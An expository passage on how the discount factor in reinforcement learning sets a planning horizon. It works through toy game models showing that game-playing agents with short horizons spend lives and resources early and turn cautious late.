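# Short planning horizons in game-playing reinforcement learning agents: how discounting leads to reckless early play

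## What a game-playing agent is trained to maximise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have long favoured games for testing it, because games keep score and a computer can replay them millions of times. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks of a single design on seven Atari 2600 games. The networks' only view of play was the screen image, and they outscored a human expert on three of the seven games.

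Game-playing agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards rather than a plain total. In a discounted sum, a reward counts for less the later it comes, and the discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how fast its weight falls. The planning horizon is, loosely, the stretch of future that still carries noticeable weight in the sum. If this horizon is short compared with the game, the play that maximises the discounted sum can be poor play over the game as a whole. Spending lives, ammunition or position early can increase the sum, and caution may increase it only once defeat is close.

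### One game and its vocabulary

In an invented arcade game, the player slides a gun along the bottom of the screen and shoots at ships that drop bombs. The player has three lives and forty shells, with no resupply. An ordinary ship is worth one point, but now and then a convoy crosses the screen, and each ship in it is worth five. The game lasts ten minutes unless the player loses all three lives sooner.

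The agent is the program that decides what the gun does. Everything else, including the score counter and the stock of shells, belongs to the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment.

A state is a description of the present moment that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. Here it consists of the positions of ships and bombs, the lives and shells left, and the time on the clock. A single screen image rarely shows all of this, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames together. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) argues that the Atari benchmark is for this reason strictly a problem of partial observation, where the agent has to act on incomplete information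 about the state. This matters for anything in short supply, because an agent with no memory and no shell count in its input cannot ration shells under any discount factor.

An action is one of the available moves (left, right, fire or do nothing), and a step is one decision. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and the agent usually repeats each action for four frames, so it takes 15 steps a second, or 9,000 in a ten-minute game. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be partly random. The reward in the Atari experiments is the change in the game score, so in the invented game it is 1 for an ordinary ship, 5 for a convoy ship and 0 on most steps.

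An episode is one run of the game as the training program defines it, which need not be a full match. Castro points out that some popular software libraries end an episode at every lost life by default, while others end it only when the game is over. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on.

### The discounted return

With discounting, the return from step *t* is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

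Here $G_t$ is the return, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, *k* is the number of additional steps of delay, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and the return is the plain sum of the rewards when γ = 1.

According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), most Atari agents of its time used γ = 0.99, which sounds close to 1. Suppose that the gun hits an ordinary ship on the next step, another 100 steps after that, and a third 1,000 steps after the first. The undiscounted return is 3. The discounted return is about 1.37, because the second hit counts for 0.37 and the third for 0.00004. (The half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, is 69 steps.)

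*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore values future points as if they counted in full but play had a 1% chance of ending at each step, even though the game has no such random cutoff.

### Value function and Bellman equation

The value function is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from a state. It depends on γ and on the policy, since a state with two lives left is worth more to a good player than to a poor one. A state's value can differ considerably from its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent moves at random, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. A square that gives a reward of 10 but then moves the agent near the edge has a value of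 8.8, while one that gives 5 and moves it somewhere safer has a value of 5.3. Many agents learn a more detailed version, the action-value function, which estimates the return for each action in each state. An agent with accurate action values can simply take the action with the highest value, without explicit lookahead, because the values already include discounted future rewards.

The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. It comes from pulling the first term out of the return, which leaves $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and then taking the average over everything that chance and the policy might do:

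$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \;\big|\; S_t = s\,\big]$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, and $v_\pi(s)$ for the true value of state *s* under that policy, i.e. the quantity that the agent's value function approximates. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average, or expected value, when the agent follows π. $S_t$ is the state at step *t* and $S_{t+1}$ the state after it, and the bar means "given that". In words, a state is worth the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the expected worth of wherever the agent then finds itself. For an agent that always picks the best action, the equation becomes

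$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(S_{t+1},a') \;\big|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\big]$$

where $q_*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return available after action *a* in state *s*, $A_t$ is the action at step *t*, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* open to the agent in the next state.

At a terminal state, where the game really ends, the second term disappears. The textbook treats the end as a state that leads only to itself and pays nothing for ever after, so its value is zero and the formula for the return needs no change. What remains is the last reward alone:

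$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,R_{t+1} \;\big|\; S_t = s\,\big] \quad \text{if the next state is certain to be terminal}$$

Suppose the agent is on its last life, shoots a one-point ship, and estimates the value of the next state at 8. With γ = 0.99, the shot is worth 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92. If a bomb lands at the same moment and ends the game, the shot is worth 1. The difference of 7.92 is the discounted value of the rewards the agent expected to collect afterwards. Dying carries no other penalty unless the designer adds a negative reward for it.

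Bootstrapping means using the value function's own estimate in place of rewards not yet observed. An agent can avoid it by playing each episode to the end and averaging the returns that followed each state. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari networks, instead adjusts its estimate after a single step, towards a target equal to the observed reward plus γ times its current estimate for the next state. At a terminal state the target is the reward alone. Suppose γ is 0.99, all estimates start at zero, a hit gives a reward of 1, and each update moves the estimate all the way to its target. On the first pass, only the state just before the hit gains value. On the second pass the state before that one rises to 0.99, and on the third its predecessor rises to 0.98. A distant reward therefore affects the estimates of earlier states one step at a time, and γ shrinks its effect at each step. Bootstrapping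 does not by itself shorten the horizon. Averaging complete discounted returns eventually gives the same values, because the Bellman equation has only one solution for a given policy.

A γ below 1 keeps the return finite for bounded rewards even if play never stops. A reward of 1 on every step, for example, adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The Bellman operator uses the right-hand side of the equation to turn one set of estimates into a new one, and a γ below 1 also makes this operator a contraction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each application therefore brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated application converges on a single answer.

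The first reason hardly applies to a game that always ends. Sutton and Barto allow γ = 1 when every episode terminates, and they call the undiscounted return appropriate for such tasks. The designer of the ten-minute shooting game can therefore choose whether to discount. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that practitioners do so largely because learning is steadier with a lower γ, even if the goal involves no discounting. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) note in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that discounting limits the effective time horizon and biases the solution.

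### The goal, the reward and the objective

The designer's goal, the reward signal and the training objective are distinct but easy to confuse. The designer wants the highest score over the whole ten minutes in the shooting game, and a win in a game against an opponent. The reward signal is a number at each step that serves as a proxy for this goal. The training algorithm maximises only the expected discounted sum of these numbers, which is called the discounted objective.

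The reward signal can differ from the goal even before discounting. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training because scores vary so much between games. They acknowledged that this could hurt play, since the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards this way for training but reports the raw game score. In the shooting game, clipping makes a convoy ship and an ordinary ship both worth 1, so the agent has no reason to save shells for the convoy, however far ahead it looks.

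Reward shaping can also lead an agent to maximise something other than winning. A reward that comes only with victory may arrive thousands of steps after the moves that earned it, so designers often add intermediate rewards, such as points for damage, to guide learning. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals this way, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Discounting makes this worse, since points for damage arrive at once and keep nearly all their weight, while a distant win keeps almost none. A badly chosen shaping reward and a steep discount can both produce an agent that attacks too much, so the two causes are hard to tell apart by watching it play.

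The reckless early play discussed here comes from the gap between the designer's goal and the discounted objective, which remains even if the reward signal matches the score exactly. Suppose an agent that never misses has one shell left, an ordinary ship in its sights, and a convoy due in 200 steps, a little over thirteen seconds. Waiting gives the higher score, because a convoy ship is worth 5 points and the ordinary ship is worth 1. But at γ = 0.99 the convoy ship counts for 5 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.67, so the agent maximises its discounted return by firing now.

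Designers sometimes want discounting to be part of the objective. With a reward only for leaving a maze and no discount, a slow escape is worth as much as a quick one, and *Brain-Inspired Planning* notes that discounting supplies the missing incentive to hurry. But researchers rarely have this in mind for Atari agents, as their scoring shows. Castro observes that they report the undiscounted total per episode, which is not the quantity most agents optimise. He asks for papers to state both the γ used in training and the γ used in evaluation, the latter normally 1 for Atari, because optimality is relative to γ. If the same algorithm runs with two discount factors, the theory alone does not settle which of the two optimal policies is better. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this complaint back to work from 1993.

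The mismatch has a name and a formula in the work of van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. Their performance metric *F* is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, and their learning metric is the expected discounted sum over an unlimited future. The metric gap is

$$\Delta_F = F(\pi^*) - F(\pi_l^*)$$

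where π* is the policy that is best by the performance metric and $\pi_l^*$ the policy that is best by the learning metric. Both policies are perfect in their own terms, so the gap contains no learning error at all. More training or a larger network would bring an agent closer to $\pi_l^*$ and leave the gap where it was.

A lower γ does not always widen the gap. Van Seijen and colleagues calculated the gap for small grid tasks in which an agent has twelve steps to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. In one task, the agent must accept a small loss to reach a large reward later, and high discount factors did better. In a second, low ones did better: the far-sighted policy went for the large object first and ran out of time for the small one, while the short-sighted policy took the near object first and collected everything. In a third, a wind that blew the agent towards a hazard made a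 middle value best, but no value closed the gap, because the best move depended on how many steps were left and the policy under the learning metric ignored that. These toy problems show that the effect of γ on the gap depends on the task, but not how large the gap is in a real game. Saving a shell for the convoy and giving up an easy point to protect a life are like the first task, because the agent accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later.

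## How a discount factor sets a horizon in seconds

A reward delayed by *k* extra steps has weight $\gamma^k$, so a larger reward later outweighs a smaller one now only if the delay is short enough. Three common measures summarize this decay as a number of steps. Multiplying that number by the length of a step in seconds gives the horizon in seconds.

### Three measures in steps

The half-life *h* is the delay for which $\gamma^h = 1/2$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

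$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

For γ = 0.99 this is 0.6931/0.01005, or 69 steps.

The mean horizon is the sum of all the weights, *S* = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + γ*S*, which gives *S* = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, the same total weight as 100 steps at full value and nothing afterwards. When γ is near 1, ln(1/γ) is almost equal to 1 − γ, so the mean horizon is about 1/ln 2, or 1.44, times the half-life.

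The ε-horizon is the delay beyond which only a share ε of the total weight remains. The weights from delay *k* onwards add up to $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing by the total leaves $\gamma^k$. Setting this share equal to ε gives

$$k_\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, rounds up to a whole step. For γ = 0.99 the 5% horizon is 299 steps and the 1% horizon 459. With ε = 1/2 the formula is the half-life again, so half of the total weight falls within one half-life. About 37% of it still lies beyond the mean horizon.

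Leike also bounds the error from ignoring rewards past the ε-horizon. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most ε times the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, so ignoring rewards past the 5% horizon can change the value by up to 5 points. This bound is weak in a game where hits are rare, because the whole discounted return may be below 5.

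Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 plans about 10 to 20 steps ahead, which is consistent with a half-life of 13.5 steps and a mean horizon of 20. He adds that any horizon is too short for some task. For example, five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess.

### From steps to seconds

The length of a step in seconds is the number of frames per decision divided by the number of frames per second. At the usual Atari settings this is 4/60 = 0.067 seconds. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is 4.6 seconds and the mean horizon is 6.7 seconds. If the agent acts on every frame and γ stays the same, both fall to a quarter of these values.

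Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe this as a difference between algorithmic time, counted in steps, and physical time. They point out that with γ fixed, an agent becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter. They correct this by raising γ to the power of the ratio of the new step length to the old one. For steps a quarter as long, 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975, and the half-life stays at 4.6 seconds.

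A designer can also choose the horizon first and calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), which studies a simulated engine, not a game, sets γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between decisions and T is the desired mean horizon. With a decision every 10 time units and a horizon of 100, γ is 0.9. In one of the study's setups, training worked better with this rule than with a single γ for all decision intervals.

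Short steps cause a problem that rescaling γ does not fix. The shorter the step, the less any single action matters, so the values of the available actions move closer together and estimation errors can exceed the differences between them. Tallec and colleagues found that standard deep Q-learning performed worse at short steps even when they rescaled γ. Repeating each action for several frames helps because it makes actions easier to tell apart and, at a given γ, lengthens the horizon in seconds. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison, found that skipping every other frame improved results in two of five environments, though it is unclear which effect was responsible. It also found that performance depends heavily on γ and recommends 0.99 as a starting point for tuning, but the horizon in seconds at that value depends on the step length.

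The table applies the formulas to Atari and to Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. OpenAI (2018) trained a team of neural networks, OpenAI Five, to play it and raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the networks observe every fourth frame, so a step lasts 4/30 ≈ 0.133 seconds.

| Game and step length | γ | ln(1/γ) | Half-life | Mean horizon | 5% horizon |
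|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, every frame (1/60 s) | 0.99 | 0.01005 | 69 × 1/60 = 1.1 s | 100 × 1/60 = 1.7 s | 299 × 1/60 = 5.0 s |
| Atari, four frames (4/60 s) | 0.99 | 0.01005 | 69 × 4/60 = 4.6 s | 100 × 4/60 = 6.7 s | 299 × 4/60 = 20 s |
| Dota 2, four frames (4/30 s) | 0.998 | 0.002002 | 346 × 4/30 = 46 s | 500 × 4/30 = 67 s | 1,497 × 4/30 = 200 s |
| Dota 2, four frames (4/30 s) | 0.9997 | 0.00030005 | 2,310 × 4/30 = 308 s (5.1 min) | 3,333 × 4/30 = 444 s (7.4 min) | 9,985 × 4/30 = 1,331 s (22 min) |

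The two Dota half-lives agree with OpenAI's figures of 46 seconds and five minutes. OpenAI also gives a half-life of 4.4 seconds for Rainbow, an Atari agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The usual Atari settings in the second row give about 4.6 seconds. OpenAI's post doesn't include the γ or step length used for its figure, so the source of the difference is unclear.

The post also gives a half-life of 46 seconds for the agent in *Observe and Look Further*. At Atari's 15 steps a second, this requires a γ of about 0.999, while Dota's longer steps give the same half-life at 0.998. Differences this small are easier to read as changes in 1 − γ, which falls from 0.002 to 0.0003 between the last two rows of the table, while the horizon grows nearly sevenfold.

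### A game that could end after any step

The reading of discounting as a constant risk that play will end is an exact equivalence, and the proof is short.

Take any game and imagine a second version of it with one extra rule. After every step a lottery stops play with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent has done. Rewards in this version count in full. The agent is sure to collect the first reward, $R_{t+1}$. It collects the second only if play survives one draw of the lottery, which has probability γ, and it collects $R_{t+k+1}$ only if play survives *k* draws, which has probability $\gamma^k$. If *N* is the number of steps before the lottery stops play, the expected total is

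$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} R_{t+k+1}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(N>k)\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1}] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1}] = \mathbb{E}[G_t]$$

where *P*(*N* > *k*) is the probability that play lasts more than *k* steps, and the expected rewards on the right are those of the original game. (If the original game ends first, the remaining rewards are zero in both versions.) The first equality needs the lottery to be independent of everything in the game. Since the result holds for every policy, the policy with the highest discounted return in the original game is also the one with the highest plain total in the imagined game. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* credits the identity to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman.

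The average number of steps in the imagined game is the sum of the probabilities *P*(*N* > *k*), which is 1/(1 − γ), so this quantity is called the mean horizon. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) proves the same equivalence for action values and expresses the risk as a hazard rate, λ = −ln γ. At γ = 0.99, the hazard rate is 0.01005 per step. With 15 steps a second, the imagined game has a 14% chance of stopping within any given second and about a 5 in 10⁴⁰ chance of lasting ten minutes.

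The discounted return and the score in the imagined game are equal only on average. In a single run, the imagined game counts each point in full until it stops at random, while the discounted return gives later points less and less weight. The agent does not need to represent an ending, because the two problems have the same best policies.

The imagined end never comes any nearer. Once play has survived *n* steps, the chance that it survives *k* more is

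$$P(N>n+k \mid N>n) = \frac{\gamma^{n+k}}{\gamma^n} = \gamma^k$$

which does not depend on *n*. A person who knows that a match will end in seven seconds knows five seconds later that two are left, and can plan for the finish. An agent with γ = 0.99 and four-frame Atari steps plays as if it had 6.7 seconds left on average, and after five seconds, or nine minutes, the figure is still 6.7.

A real clock gives a very different pattern of weights. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) uses the general rule that the weight of a step is the probability that the episode lasts at least that long. In a game that always lasts 9,000 steps, every step up to the last has weight 1 and everything later has weight 0, and the number of steps left falls by one each time the agent acts. Constant discounting corresponds to the special case of a constant hazard. (An uncertain hazard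 rate leads to other curves, including the hyperbolic one.)

The agent also cannot make the imagined ending less likely by playing carefully. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* cautions that a constant γ may model random endings inaccurately when they depend on states or actions. In most games they do, since careless play loses lives. Real deaths still count in the discounted problem, but the agent faces the imagined risk in addition to them.

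If the only reward comes with victory, the discounted return is proportional to the probability of winning before the imagined end. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) derives a result of this kind for a controller that must reach a target before it hits a failure state, with discounting as a random time limit that can expire first. Suppose a slow plan wins with probability 0.9 after 400 steps and a quick plan wins with probability 0.5 after 300. At γ = 0.99, the slow plan has a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 0.016 and the quick one 0.5 × 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.025. The agent therefore takes the quick plan, which would win 6.7 seconds sooner but is 40 percentage points less likely to win.

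*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies when this bias disappears. If all episodes have the same length and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every plan's value by the same factor, so any γ above 0 gives the same best strategy. If success can end an episode early, discounting favours early success unless γ = 1.

### A fading weight, not a wall

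An agent with a horizon of 6.7 seconds can still act on rewards that come much later. Suppose the screen is empty and the only ship left in the game will appear in 3,000 steps, or 200 seconds. At γ = 0.99, the reward for hitting it has a weight of about 8 in 10¹⁴. But if no other reward is available and moving into position carries no penalty, the best policy is still to move into position, because a tiny positive return is higher than zero. Fedus and colleagues note that all discounting schemes lead to the same best policy when one path serves both short-term and long-term interests.

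Discounting changes the choice when a nearer reward competes with a later one, and then the sizes of the rewards matter as well. A reward *B* times as large as an immediate one is worth waiting for if the delay is shorter than

$$\frac{\ln B}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

steps. This is the ε-horizon with ε = 1/*B*. At γ = 0.99, a five-point convoy ship is worth more than an immediate one-point ship up to a delay of 160 steps, or 10.7 seconds. The agent with one shell left and a convoy 200 steps away was past that limit, so it fired at once. A hundredfold reward would be worth waiting for up to 458 steps, about half a minute.

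For the agent with one shell, the best choice flips at a γ of about 0.992, so raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 makes the agent wait. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* cites a 1966 result by Smallwood that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ divides into a finite number of intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each. A longer horizon can therefore leave an agent's best play unchanged until γ crosses a boundary between intervals.

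All of this describes the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends, where moving left is the best action everywhere for any γ. A learner that stored a separate value for every state and action did well at all discount factors. Learners that shared values between neighbouring states failed when γ fell below a threshold, which was higher when they shared more widely. Making the rewards 100 times larger did not help, so small numbers alone were not the cause. The researchers attribute the failures to the action gaps (the differences in value between the best and second-best action), which vary enormously from state to state at low γ. Neural networks also share what they learn between states, so a game-playing agent may miss a distant reward even when nothing nearer competes with it.

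Authors use the term "effective horizon" for different quantities. Hutter means the half-life, Leike the ε-horizon, and the detonation-engine study 1/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 are 69, 299 and 100 steps respectively. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) instead mean roughly the number of moves a program must search ahead to find the best next action if it judges the resulting positions by playing on at random. This measures how hard a game is to learn, and they calculate it with γ = 1. In about two-thirds of the 155 game environments they examined, the program did not need to search beyond the next action. A game can therefore have a very short effective horizon in this sense even if the agent playing it has a γ close to 1.

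## Why spare resources are spent early and caution comes late

A spare life, an unused bomb and a strong position are valuable mostly for what they allow later, and discounting reduces that later value. Three small models show the effect for a single-use item, a stock of lives, and a reward that comes only with victory or defeat. Their numbers are invented and their results are plain arithmetic, so they describe the best policy at a given γ, not the behaviour of any trained agent. Times in seconds assume the usual Atari rate of 15 steps a second unless the text gives another half-life.

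### An item that works once

Suppose the agent holds a bomb that clears the screen. Dropping it now is worth *a* points, and dropping it on a convoy *k* steps later is worth *b* points. As with the last shell, the agent waits only if $\gamma^k b > a$, which limits the wait to log₂(*b*/*a*) half-lives. If the convoy is worth three times as much, the limit is 1.58 half-lives. That is 3.2 seconds for a half-life of 2 seconds, 7.3 seconds for an Atari agent with γ = 0.99, whose half-life is 4.6 seconds, and 73 seconds for a half-life of 46 seconds.

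Increasing the later reward does very little to make the agent wait. Doubling it extends the longest wait the agent will accept by only one half-life, the time it takes discounting to halve a reward's value. An Atari agent with γ = 0.99 would hold the bomb for two minutes only if using it later were worth about 72 million times as much as using it now.

Suppose the convoy arrives five minutes into the game and ordinary ships pass all the time. If the agent picks up the bomb a minute before the convoy arrives, it drops the bomb on the first ordinary ship. If it picks up the bomb five seconds before, it waits for the convoy. An onlooker would see waste early on and thrift later, although the agent follows the same rule in both cases.

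Few games announce when the better opportunity will come. If a convoy turns up on each step with probability *p*, the discounted worth of holding on to the bomb is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k(1-p)^{k-1}p\,b = \frac{\gamma p b}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and *b* = 3*a*, this is more than *a* when the average wait is below 198 steps, or 13.2 seconds. The limit for a convoy with a known arrival time was 7.3 seconds. Uncertainty makes the agent somewhat more patient here because the convoy sometimes comes early, and its reward is then discounted only slightly.

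### Spare lives

In the second model the agent chooses on every step between safe and risky play. Safe play earns 1 point and loses a life with probability 0.002. Risky play earns 2 points and loses a life with probability 0.02. The game has no clock and ends with the last life. If $V_L$ is the value of having *L* lives under the best policy, and $V_0 = 0$, the Bellman equation is

$$V_L = \max\begin{cases} 1 + \gamma\,(0.998\,V_L + 0.002\,V_{L-1}) & \text{safe} \\ 2 + \gamma\,(0.98\,V_L + 0.02\,V_{L-1}) & \text{risky}\end{cases}$$

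Subtracting one line from the other shows that risk pays when

$$1 > \gamma \times 0.018 \times (V_L - V_{L-1})$$

The left side is the extra point, and the right side is the extra chance of losing a life multiplied by the discounted value of that life.

Without discounting, safe play is best however many lives remain. A life lasts 500 steps on average under safe play and earns 500 points, while under risky play it lasts 50 steps and earns 100. Each life is therefore worth 500 points, and the extra risk loses an expected 0.018 × 500 = 9 points a step. Three lives yield an expected 1,500 points.

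At γ = 0.99, safe play is still better on the last life. It is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.998) = 83.5, while risky play is worth only 67.1, so $V_1$ = 83.5. With two lives, playing riskily on the spare life and safely on the last is worth 122.6, compared with 97.3 for playing safely on both, so $V_2$ = 122.6. The spare life adds 39.1 to the agent's value, so the extra risk reduces expected future value by 0.99 × 0.018 × 39.1 = 0.70, which is less than the one point gained by playing riskily. With three lives, the reduction is only 0.46.

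So the agent plays recklessly with its first two lives and carefully with the third. Its expected score is 100 + 100 + 500 = 700 points, less than half of the 1,500 it could have expected from playing all three carefully. On average, the two spare lives last 6.7 seconds in total, and the last one lasts 33 seconds.

The reason is that the last life starts paying at once, whereas a spare life pays only after the life before it has gone. Under safe play that moment is on average 500 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 the wait multiplies the value of the later life by

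$$\frac{\gamma \times 0.002}{1-0.998\,\gamma} = 0.165$$

A second safely played life is thus worth 13.8 points to the agent instead of 83.5, and the value of each further life shrinks by the same factor again. The agent readily gives up spare lives because the points they would earn come later and are discounted.

The table gives the best policy at several discount factors for an agent that starts with three lives. The score is the undiscounted total.

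| γ | Half-life | Three lives left | Two lives left | Last life | Expected score | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 s | risky | risky | risky | 300 | 10 s |
| 0.99 | 4.6 s | risky | risky | safe | 700 | 40 s |
| 0.997 | 15 s | risky | safe | safe | 1,100 | 70 s |
| 0.999 | 46 s | safe | safe | safe | 1,500 | 100 s |
| 1 | no limit | safe | safe | safe | 1,500 | 100 s |

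At γ = 0.95, the agent takes risks even on its last life, because risky play there has a value of 29.0, compared with 19.3 for safe play. An agent therefore becomes cautious late only if its horizon is long enough for it to protect its last life but too short for it to protect the earlier ones. With a shorter horizon, it is reckless throughout.

Setting the two sides of the risk condition equal gives the discount factor above which safe play is best with *L* lives:

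$$\gamma_L = \frac{1}{0.998 + (0.018 \times 0.002^{\,L-1})^{1/L}}$$

The agent plays safely only if γ is above a bound, which is 0.9843 for one life, 0.9960 for two, 0.9978 for three, 0.9989 for five and 0.9991 for six. An agent with γ = 0.999 therefore plays safely with up to five lives but takes risks with six. The bound keeps rising towards 1 as lives are added, so for any γ below 1, some number of lives will make the agent careless. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Schwartz with a similar general result, that however close γ is to 1, standard discounted learning can still miss the best policy in some problem.

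However, the horizon can be shorter than the game. A discount half-life of about 21 seconds is enough to make the agent protect all three lives, even though they last 100 seconds on average under safe play.

A health bar works like a stock of lives if only the last hit does any harm. An agent with a short planning horizon would then trade blows freely at full health and retreat when one more hit would kill it. With either lives or health, the agent behaves this way only if it can observe how much it has left and the episode continues after a lost life.

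### Hurrying wins and putting off losses

Many games give no reward until the end, when a win brings +1 and a loss −1. If a plan wins with probability *w* and the game ends after *k* steps, its discounted value is

$$\gamma^k\big[w-(1-w)\big] = \gamma^k(2w-1)$$

When *w* is above one half, the value is positive and delay shrinks it, so discounting makes the favourite hurry. The same γ makes the underdog stall, because the value is negative when *w* is below one half and delay brings it closer to zero.

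Suppose an agent can attack now with a 60% chance of winning, or build up its forces for *k* steps and then attack with an 80% chance. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, attacking now is worth 0.2 and building up first is worth 0.6γ^k. The agent therefore attacks now if γ^k is below one third, which happens when the build-up takes longer than about 1.58 half-lives of the discount. At γ = 0.99, a build-up of 110 steps, a little over seven seconds, is enough to make it attack now. With a half-life of 46 seconds, the limit is 73 seconds.

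If a loss brought 0 instead of −1, the hasty plan would be worth 0.6 and the build-up plan 0.8γ^k, and the agent would attack whenever the build-up took more than 0.42 half-lives, or 1.9 seconds at γ = 0.99. The penalty for losing makes the agent more patient in this example because it lowers the value of the hasty plan more, since that plan loses twice as often.

With discounting, a losing agent gains by delaying its loss. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent can either gamble at once on a 30% chance of winning or stall for *k* steps and then certainly lose. The gamble is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and stalling is worth −γ^k. Without discounting, the agent gambles, since −0.4 is better than −1. With discounting, it stalls if γ^k is below 0.4, which requires holding out for more than 1.32 half-lives. That is 6.1 seconds at γ = 0.99 and 61 seconds with a half-life of 46 seconds.

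In general the agent turns down a winning chance of *w* if

$$w < \frac{1-\gamma^k}{2}$$

so an agent that could put off defeat for ever would refuse even a 49% chance of victory. To an observer this may look like stubborn defence, although it gives away the agent's only chance. The stalling depends on the negative reward. If a loss brought 0, stalling would be worth nothing and the agent would take the gamble at any γ above 0.

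*An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) uses this effect on purpose. In its mathematical game, one player gets −1 when the game ends and 0 before that, so discounting encourages this player to postpone the end as long as possible.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which only success is rewarded. A short route reaches the goal with probability *p*, while two longer routes always reach it but take one or two extra steps, depending on chance. If *p* is 0.9 and one or two extra steps are equally likely, the short route has the higher discounted value when γ is below about 0.93, and a longer route has the higher value when γ is above that.

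Their aim is to make language models reach correct answers with fewer words, so they want some hurry and ask how much discounting they can afford. When the only reward is 1 for success, and γ is close to 1, the discounted value is roughly

$$p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

where *p* is now the success probability of any policy and *L* the average number of steps in its successful runs. For γ close enough to 1, differences in *p* decide the matter and *L* only breaks ties. The agent then takes the quickest of the most reliable policies. Ayoub and colleagues call the value above which the best policies no longer change the Blackwell discount factor, and they note that it lies closer to 1 when the rival policies are nearly as good.

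*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* offers a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the policies. If a game lasts at most *H* steps and success pays 1, the discounted value falls short of the success probability by at most ξ provided that

$$\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$$

For a ten-minute Atari game of 9,000 steps and a tolerance of five percentage points, γ has to be at least 0.9999943, which means a half-life of two and a quarter hours. This worst-case bound covers every policy, including one that wins only on the last step, and most games would need a much shorter half-life.

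### Late caution without a change of preference

From the first step, the policy of an agent that starts with three lives prescribes risky play with three or two lives left and safe play with one. The agent becomes cautious after losing its second life because it is following that policy, although the change can look like learning from the loss.

Exponential discounting guarantees this kind of consistency. Take a reward *a* at time *m* and another reward *b* at a later time *n*. Seen from any earlier time *t*, the ratio of their discounted values is

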